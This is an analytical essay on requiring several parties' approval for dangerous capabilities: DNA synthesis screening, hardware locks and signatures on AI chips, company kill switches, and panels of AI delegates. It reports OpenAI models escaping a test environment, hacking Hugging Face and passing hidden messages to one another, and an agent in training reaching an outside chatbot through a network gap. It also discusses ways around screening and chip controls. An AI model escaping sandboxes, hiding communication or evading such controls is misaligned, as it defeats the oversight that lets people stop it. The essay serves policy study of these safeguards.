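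Federal agencies do most of the jobs that a sovereign does for a two-person rule. NIST tests the screeners, partly by trying to fool them. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the Department of Health and Human Services will keep the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. The government must review the policy at least every four years.

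The penalties are financial. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Institutions may also face claims under the law against defrauding the government. These penalties are a serious threat to a university but much less of a threat to a person who has no grant.

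The policy's main gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may decide to screen all customers, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

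王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarized in Chinese what biosecurity experts told the journal Science about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, also welcomed the policy and expected it to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

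Esvelt's point bears on how well the officers, the keyholders who are supposed to know the laboratory and its staff, will do their job. Evidence from hospitals suggests that people who have to make many routine checks do them badly.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Congress could require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do so, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January 2026. The bill also provides for audits and for tests in which people try to get past the screening, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. House members introduced a related bill, H.R. 10197, on August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

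Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. NTI wants legislators to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want a mandate, because they now compete with companies that save money by not screening.

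Other countries are moving at different speeds. The table draws mainly on Mehta and Hopkins.

| Place | Measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2026 policy | Taking effect in stages | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
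| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over other provisions | Suppliers, including private ones |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance from 2024 | Published | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| China and India | No national screening policy | None | Nobody, though some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily |

The European proposal has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue. It would also require benchtop machines to have built-in screening (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). Laws elsewhere can regulate pathogens strictly but include few rules on DNA orders. France now regulates synthetic genetic material from listed organisms, but it has not told suppliers how to screen, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

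American rules could have some effect abroad without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell to them, so Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That seems optimistic unless suppliers apply the same checks to customers in other countries. Still, a large buyer can set terms for companies it has no power to punish, which may be useful where there is no sovereign.

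### What would more keyholders add?

A real k-of-n rule for DNA would require several people to judge the same order. Doing this for every order would make little sense, since more than 99% of the genes in SecureDNA's test passed. But if a worldwide system turned down 100 orders a day and five people examined each of those, they would do 500 reviews a day. Many of these orders would be repeats from laboratories that already had permission, so the reviewers could concentrate on new or unusual requests.

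Any exemption for a pathogen that could start a pandemic could require approval from three of five reviewers. The biosafety officer could be one of them, because the officer knows the laboratory. The others could be specialists from different institutions, and preferably from different countries. An officer deciding alone might not understand the sequence, might want to please a famous professor, or might have had the security key stolen. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one such failure would not be enough to get an exemption approved.

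Reviewers would need to see the orders they were approving, but SecureDNA is designed to hide orders from everyone except the customer and the supplier. A company might not want to show its vaccine designs to scientists who could work for a competitor. Reviewers could also learn which less familiar sequences the system flags as dangerous, and its designers want to keep that information from spreading. Restricting human review to a few exemptions would limit both problems.

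Delay is a smaller worry than it was with nuclear missiles. Most orders would not need approval, and a few days' wait rarely ruins a research project. During an outbreak, a day could matter a lot, so laboratories that work on vaccines might need approval in advance. Advance approval would have the same weakness as SecureDNA's current exemptions, but it would be less worrying if three independent people had agreed to it and it expired quickly.

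The benefit depends mostly on how many people can avoid the gate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a single reviewer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests and a 3-of-5 panel with independent errors wrongly approves 0.86%. Suppose also that everyone who avoids the gate gets the DNA. The table shows how often a dangerous attempt to get DNA would then succeed.

| Attempts that avoid the gate | Success with one reviewer | Success with a 3-of-5 panel |
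|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 31% |
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 1.8% |

If 30% of attempts bypass review, adding four reviewers to the first lowers the success rate from 37% to 31%. Keeping one reviewer and halving the share of attempts that bypass review would lower it to about 24%. Extra reviewers help much more when very few attempts bypass review. If only 1% do, adding the four reviewers cuts the success rate by a factor of about six.

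These percentages are invented, and obtaining DNA is only one step towards making a pathogen. But the real situation is probably still closer to the top of the table than the bottom, so for now, persuading more suppliers to screen properly would do more good than adding reviewers at the suppliers that already do.

Dividing control of the SecureDNA Foundation's signing keys among several organizations would be worthwhile immediately. The keys can affect every exemption at once, and dividing them would not slow down any orders.

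### Where the chokepoint ends

Only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify, according to the map of suppliers that Zakaria and colleagues cite. This is consistent with the estimate that consortium members handle 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, since a few large companies make most of the DNA. But market share is the wrong measure here, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier, however small. Researchers in 15 African countries said the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules about it.

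Suppliers that do screen can also make mistakes. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organization with no laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 suppliers tested, 36 shipped what it had ordered. These included 12 of the 13 consortium members, even though the members had common standards and a reputation to protect.

The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of 700 suppliers screened, 140 still would not, so the group wants to avoid publishing anything that would help a malicious customer find them. Someone who had to guess would probably start with a supplier that screens, and might be reported to the police after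 the first attempt. Incomplete screening is therefore more useful than it looks, but only while attackers don't know which suppliers don't screen.

Machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that the American policy applies only to new machines. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the owner of a synthesizer without a hardware lock can ignore the screening system, and that no software can prevent this. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out, if every manufacturer fits locks to the new ones.

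Some dangerous organisms can be obtained without synthetic DNA, from animals, soil, sick people or laboratory freezers. Anthrax is one of them, so screening every DNA order in the world would not have stopped the 2001 anthrax letters. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering new sequences. DNA synthesis is closest to a chokepoint for viruses that no longer circulate, such as smallpox, because they have no natural source left.

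Screening may become less effective over time. It works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one on a list, and AI tools can increasingly design proteins that do the same job as known ones but have different sequences. Baum and colleagues expect screening to prevent widespread access to pandemic pathogens for many years, but they also expect these tools to gradually undermine it. They suggest controlling access to the design tools.

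They also propose keeping encrypted records of every DNA order and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for the source. Several keyholders would have to agree before anyone could read the records, but nobody would need their permission to order DNA. The scheme would protect scientists' privacy in ordinary times and might deter a person who feared being caught, but it would not deter someone who didn't expect to survive.

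Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary, but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against pandemics that nobody started on purpose.

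## Can running AI at large scale be made to need several parties' agreement?

Running thousands of AI systems takes a large number of computer chips for as long as the work lasts, so whoever controls the chips can withdraw permission partway through. Someone making a virus, by contrast, may need only one delivery of DNA.

*Large-scale autonomous deployment* means running many copies of a capable AI system that act without a person approving each step. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A malicious user might use as many agents to hack hospitals and power grids.

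A company can require two people to agree before anyone copies the file containing a model's *weights*, the numbers the model learns in training. But anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so a single leak permanently ends the rule's control over who can run it.

The approval requirement could instead be enforced inside the chips or in the data centers that house them. A lock inside a chip still works after someone moves the chip. A data center's operator can stop jobs or cut the power with existing equipment, but can also choose not to.

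An AI agent also needs credentials to act in the world, such as passwords, bank accounts and permission to control equipment. A bank could require several approvals before an agent spends more than a certain amount. But capable AI systems can sometimes break into computer systems without credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

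Many proposals focus on computing power because it is easy to measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that tests of a model's dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas anyone can count calculations. They mention possible limits of 10²⁵ calculations for training one model and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster of chips. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training limit in about 28 hours. But a limit on training doesn't restrict models that already exist, and their owners can run as many copies as they have chips for.

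### Three signatures a week

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed fitting industrial AI chips with a trusted component that lets them keep running only if three major international bodies all sign each week (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). This would apply to both training and running AI, and at least one of the three bodies would have no military ties. Buterin would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would turn to the chip controls only if stronger measures were needed.

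The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for one or two years. The bodies would withhold their signatures if, for instance, AI systems close to superintelligence started doing things that risked a catastrophe. Buterin leaves out consumer devices, which is partly why he doesn't aim for 100%. He expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

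One set of signatures would serve every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't authorize one company's chips without authorizing everyone else's. They might still try to pass the signatures secretly to a favored government. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. (The chips could check three separate signatures or a single threshold signature.)

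Buterin writes that this ability would do developers little harm until someone used it. That is true only if the bodies almost never miss a week by accident. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks, perhaps because of a power cut, a lost key or a budget dispute. Three bodies signing weekly must provide 156 signatures a year, and the chance that they miss none is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%. There is therefore about a 79% chance that the chips would stop at least once in a given year.

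If two signatures out of three were enough, an accidental halt would happen only if at least two bodies missed the same week. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% per week and 1.5% per year.

The drawback is that one worried body could no longer stop the chips alone. Suppose that in a real emergency each body has a 30% chance of signing anyway, because it misreads the danger or gives in to pressure. The table compares four rules, again assuming the bodies fail independently.

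| Signatures needed to keep running | Accidental halt within a year | Bodies needed to halt the chips | Chips keep running in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 79% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 1.5% | 2 | 22% |
| 1-of-3 | 0.005% | 3 | 66% |
| 4-of-5 | 5.0% | 2 | 3.1% |

The 4-of-5 rule stops the chips in an emergency almost as reliably as Buterin's rule and causes far fewer accidental shutdowns. The hard part would be finding five suitable bodies that don't all depend on the same few governments.

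Another remedy is to let signatures overlap. If the bodies still signed every week but each signature lasted two weeks, an accidental halt under the 3-of-3 rule would happen only if the same body missed two weeks in a row. If misses were independent, the yearly chance of an accidental halt would fall from 79% to about 1.5%. But a deliberate halt could take up to two weeks instead of one, which might be too slow for an AI system that is already spreading.

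The lock also has to be in place years before anyone needs it. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and, starting today, every new industrial chip has a lock. Unlocked chips would supply half the total after one year and a quarter after two. The bodies could not cut computing power by 90% until more than three years had passed, or by 99% until nearly seven had, unless someone removed or converted the old chips.

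### Chips with adjustable rules

Buterin's lock would stop a hospital's chips along with everyone else's. A more elaborate design, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), could treat different jobs differently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The paper is the first part of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

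Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt them, keep track of the work and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys inside. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

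In the simplest use, a company could prove to outsiders that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything about its methods. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might block very large jobs unless the owner had a current license, or stop working if the chip was too far from a known landmark. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices could require several states' approval for actions such as a large new training run, which would be a true multi-party rule.

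FlexHEG could also protect model weights. The guarantee processor could encrypt a model before it left the device, so that only certain other devices could run it, with its safeguards on. An owner could then let people in other countries use the model without giving them a copy. This would help with large-scale deployment, because anyone who stole the encrypted file couldn't run it on ordinary chips.

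No chip can determine why someone wants a job done. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which looks the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. A FlexHEG rule could limit how much of this work anyone does, but someone else would have to judge whether it was legitimate.

FlexHEG would build on some existing technology. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, some AI chips could already encrypt their work and prove facts about their own security settings, but not yet for jobs spread across several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this, and Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. Open-source designs for security chips also existed. The second part of the study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,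 2025), covers options ranging from new hardware to changes in software alone. But nobody had combined the existing parts into a system that rival states could trust, and in June 2025 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called FlexHEGs "conceptual". Petrie and colleagues expected the strongest physical security to take several years.

### Who approves a change in the rules?

Whoever writes the guarantee processor's software controls the chips. In *Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal for enforcing rules on AI systems, the machine that enforces the rules would accept new ones only if M out of N authorized people had signed them, each with a private key held on a USB device. The rules and signatures could be sent over insecure routes because the machine would detect any alteration.

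*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the FlexHEG study, examines this choice most closely. It starts with a small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer builds into every device. All approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, and the chips then lock unless they have a new version. If the approvers can't agree on one, a majority can extend the old version.

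This scheme requires unanimity to change the rules but only a majority to continue under them. It is much less prone to accidental lockdown than a weekly 3-of-3 rule. If each of three approvers missed 1% of deadlines, the chance of one in a year with four deadlines would be about 0.1%. But a majority could keep the existing rules indefinitely, so one alarmed state could not halt anything.

Unanimity makes it hard for one group of states to write rules that serve its own political ends. But it also means a new restriction takes effect only when the state least worried about the danger agrees. Each added approver raises the chance that one will be very relaxed about risk.

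The alternative is an ordinary k-of-n vote, possibly with more votes for some states than for others. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major powers would accept this without enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise a coalition could slow down the type of chip that one country mainly uses, or force the country with the best AI to share it. If there were ten votes and a change needed seven, a state would need four votes for a veto. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is three here and one vote too few.)

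Approvers could also abuse the power to extend old rules. Suppose they all agree on stricter rules, but one then secretly signs an extension of the old ones for use in its own data centers. If an extension needs only one signature, those chips will accept it because they cannot detect that newer rules exist. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could threaten to withhold their signatures and let every chip lock unless the third met their demands. Publishing every signature, as in Buterin's scheme, would at least stop the extension from being secret.

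The threat would be worse from a state that could bypass the locks on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running. This is a serious objection to any scheme in which chips stop when signatures are missing, including Buterin's.

Aarne and Petrie's best answer is a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent set of modest permissions that chips would return to when their rules expired. Small jobs would always be possible, whatever the approvers did. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. Hospitals and small businesses could keep working through a halt, and states might be more willing to give up their vetoes. But a baseline ruleset would be very difficult to build into early versions.

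### Inside the AI companies

Multi-party control of AI already exists inside some companies. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* lists unreleased model weights among the assets essential to protect. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its security measures included two-party authorization for access to weights. This rule makes it harder for a single disgruntled employee, or a hacker with one employee's password, to steal a model.

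OpenAI tightened its controls after its models attacked Hugging Face. Part of the problem was that the models used a route the company had not guarded. They left messages for one another in an internal service for fetching software components, and reached the internet through the same service. Restricting who may open a file of weights would not have prevented this.

OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. Before each move, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In September, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured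 safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error.

OpenAI has also built a central switch, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that is connected to every job in which a research model produces output. It can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay exists because computers check whether a job still has permission to run and briefly store the answer. As with Buterin's weekly signature, permission expires unless it is renewed, but here it expires in seconds instead of days. If Control Room fails, model output also stops.

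A fast switch saves time only after someone decides to use it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause. An international panel would probably take longer to decide, since its members would first have to get the facts from the company.

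The August pause and this one show that a company can stop its own work without a treaty or special chips. But OpenAI is the sovereign here, because it chooses the reviewers, owns the switch, writes the rules and can change them. Wu and colleagues count approvals under the same control as one, so by their method an advisory group and a board committee add little protection against OpenAI, since both belong to it. Laws in California and the European Union, to which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds, add some outside pressure, but neither law gives an outsider a key to Control Room.

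Adding an outside keyholder would be technically easy. Control Room could, for example, require a daily signature from two of three independent institutes for the largest jobs to continue. The institutes would need enough access to understand what the models were doing, and OpenAI would have to accept that the institutes might stop its work while its competitors continued theirs.

### Models that anyone can download

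Controls at OpenAI or Anthropic don't affect *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best of these are not far behind closed models. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI abilities. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

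The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and put it at about 4.4 months.

So even perfect control over access to the weights of every closed model would delay a determined user by only a few months. The delay might be somewhat longer for the most dangerous abilities, because companies keep some models private before releasing them, and a general score may not reflect skill at hacking or biology. A few months could be enough to fix the software flaws that a new model finds, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine against every virus that a model might help someone make.

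Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Governments could forbid new releases, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish.

Requiring several parties to approve the use of industrial chips could limit large-scale deployment even after a model's weights are public, though it can't prevent small-scale use. A person who downloads a powerful model can run a few copies on rented or second-hand equipment, but running 10,000 agents for months takes far more hardware. The requirement would therefore offer some protection against dangers that grow with the number of agents, such as a wave of cyberattacks. It would offer less if one copy is enough to help someone design a pathogen.

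### Chips outside the gate

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, although the best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker than those in data centers. They think training a frontier model across many home computers is unlikely ever to be practical, and that intelligence agencies would notice anyone buying enough consumer chips to build a large cluster. They accept that malicious people could still get enough computing power to adapt and run models, but argue that this would rarely be a serious threat because FlexHEG would prevent those people from getting the weights of powerful models.

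That last step no longer looks safe, because open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so a person with consumer chips can already get powerful weights. The exemption may still be right, since the alternative is putting locks in hundreds of millions of home computers, but it leaves a larger gap than Aarne and Petrie expected.

More efficient software also makes the hole larger over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given task halves every year, and a halt cuts available computing by 90%. Two years later, the remaining 10% could do as much as 40% of the original chips could when the halt began. After a 99% cut, the figure would be only 4%, so the last few percent matter a great deal. (This assumes that research on efficiency continues during the halt and that nobody adds unlocked chips.)

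Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts regularly lower the limits as software improves, using tests of what models can do with less computing. Aarne and Petrie argue instead that efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, so the strongest models will stay ahead and their owners can use them to defend everyone else. They conclude that governing the moving frontier is enough. This is plausible for computer security, where a better model can find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them. It is harder to believe for biological weapons, because the defender has to manufacture defenses and persuade people to use them, and the attacker may need to succeed only once.

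Someone might also break the locks. A large illegal deployment would require tampering with many chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a model might require tampering with only one. They suggest randomly selecting one in every thousand finished devices and examining it in detail. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of finding at least one rigged device if an attacker had slipped 1,000 into the supply, but only a 0.1% chance if the attacker had slipped in one. Random inspection is therefore good protection against large illegal deployments but very poor protection against the theft of a model using a single rigged device.

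The locks could contain a trick, as with the sealed sensors for nuclear tests. For states that don't trust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ, which is a 2-of-2 rule inside the chip. This would also protect countries that trust neither side, as long as the two sides don't collude. The enclosure is harder to share because a physical seal can't be mathematically proven sound. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

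Armed forces may be the biggest gap. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI and expects governments to exempt their own from any ordinary safety law, so he wants one signature to authorize every chip. But this gives an army a strong reason to avoid the chips, because three foreign officials could switch off its equipment during a war. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without locks. Whether anyone could make chip manufacturers comply is a political question.

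Buterin himself calls liability and the hardware pause "only temporary stopgaps". He estimates that anything that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. He would use the extra time to strengthen computer security, protect against pandemics and help people resist manipulation, and he thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. On that estimate, a two-year halt would use up two of the five years, so its value depends almost entirely on how much of this defensive work people finish before it ends.

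## Who should hold the keys if each person has an AI delegate?

Biosafety officers, companies and governments all have their own reasons to approve or refuse a request. If every person had a capable AI delegate, a gate could require approval from strangers' delegates instead. When a scientist requested DNA from a virus that could start a pandemic, the gate would release it only if the delegates of several people unconnected to the scientist agreed. The keyholders would change with every request, so an attacker would have no fixed group to target.

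This idea has no developed literature, though several writers have come near it. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) summarizes a book by Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson about how people and AI systems could cooperate without a central ruler. One of the book's chapters, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, proposes "active shields", networks of sensors and defensive machines that monitor one another as well as everyone else. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets for AI agents with audits, reputations and human checks on actions that affect the outside world. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that faithfully represent people, negotiating and verifying things for them. None of these works appears to set out a rule under which strangers' delegates must approve a catastrophic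 capability.

### Eight thousand accomplices

Letting requesters choose their own keyholders would ruin the scheme. Even if only one person in a million would approve every request, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and the requester may need only three.

Delegates would also make those people easier to find. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, another chapter of the same book, envisions AI assistants that search for suitable partners while their owners sleep. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that they will dramatically lower the costs of searching and bargaining. This would help people find accomplices as well as co-founders.

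If the gate draws three delegates at random and all three must agree, the 8,000 hardly matter, because the chance of drawing three of them is one in a billion billion. A request that fools or tempts many more people is a bigger worry. If 1% of delegates would approve it, the chance that all three approve is 0.01³, or one in a million.

That probability is for a single draw. After 1,000 fresh draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. Software that submitted a request every second would make 1,000 draws in 17 minutes and a million in less than 12 days. After a million draws, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

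The gate therefore has to limit retries, but it doesn't have to ban them. If each delegate approves 90% of legitimate requests, a panel of three approves 73%. Allowing one appeal to a new panel raises that to 93%, while the chance of approving the dangerous request rises only to two in a million.

A limit on retries needs a record of refusals. An attempt has to count from the moment the gate draws the panel, or requesters will withdraw whenever they dislike the names. Silence has to count as a refusal, or at least use up an attempt, because otherwise an attacker could knock unfriendly delegates offline and get replacements. The record has to cover what people ask for as well as who asks, since a refused requester could get a friend to submit the same request with small changes. Deciding whether two requests are the same takes judgment, which is awkward for a system meant to run without anyone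 in charge.

The new panel shouldn't see the earlier refusal before it votes, just as a second radiologist shouldn't see the first one's decision. The gate can use the record to count attempts without showing it to the delegates.

Someone also has to make the draw. Several rival organizations could each commit to a secret random number, then reveal the numbers and add them up. Nobody could predict the total if even one of them had chosen honestly. An organization that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number and force a new draw, so refusing would have to carry a penalty.

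### What counts as unrelated?

Courts draw juries at random but still remove anyone connected with the case. A gate would need to screen people in a similar way. For this purpose, two people are *unrelated* if neither controls the other, neither has an unusually large stake in the other's request, and no third party controls both their delegates.

Random selection almost eliminates personal ties between a requester and the panel. If a requester knows 1,000 people, the chance that any of them is among three people drawn from 8 billion is less than one in two million. Random selection protects much less well against large groups. A government that ruled 1.4 billion people and could dictate how their delegates voted would control every vote on about one panel in 190.

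Companies could be a bigger problem than countries. If one company's model ran 40% of the world's delegates, one panel in 16 would run entirely on that model. The three principals might be strangers on different continents, but the company could change all three votes with a single software update. Wu and colleagues would count such a panel as one keyholder under their method for counting approvals. Limiting each panel to one delegate per country and one per model maker would fix both problems, as long as the countries and companies aren't secretly working together.

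Financial interests are harder to deal with. Millions of people own a little of a drug company through their pensions, and everyone has an interest in avoiding a pandemic. The gate could reasonably exclude employees, large shareholders and competitors, and ignore the rest.

The gate also needs evidence of who each principal is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes digital credentials that would let outsiders verify that an AI agent acts for a specific person and has that person's permission for specific actions. Such a credential could help keep out fake principals. It wouldn't show that two real people were unconnected. Checking that would require information about their employers, investments and nationality, which many people would rather keep private.

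### Different makers, similar mistakes

Even delegates with no common controller may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

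Models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The wrong answers of a Google model and a model from a company called Writer matched more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A rule of one delegate per model maker could count that pair as two keyholders.

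More recent models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two AI-written responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

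By a common formula, n judges with a correlation of r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tried adding weaker models that anyone can download.

| Panel | Independent judges it was worth, mixed questions | Majority right, mixed questions | Majority right, safety questions |
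|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The weaker models made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. On mixed questions, the three strong models did best without the weaker ones. On safety questions, where the strong models had lost most of their advantage, the panel of eleven did best. With only 300 safety questions, though, a three-point gap could be chance.

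A correlation this large would make the one-in-a-million figure far too low. If two delegates each approve 1% of dangerous requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will approve the same dangerous request 0.56% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, three delegates would all approve about 0.4% of dangerous requests, or one in 250. Nobody has measured the correlation for requests like these, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

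Other studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, while the corresponding figure for human judges was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable minority views. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that level, 30 estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family than among models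 from different families.

Deciding whether a request will end in disaster is partly forecasting, where AI models' errors look even more correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o and to older versions of Claude and Gemini. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 probably overstates the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

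However, some evidence suggests that models often make different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared four models' translations of Buddhist texts from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error in only one model's translation. But reviewers judged only 278 of the 600 translations of those passages, so the models may have shared more errors than this count shows.

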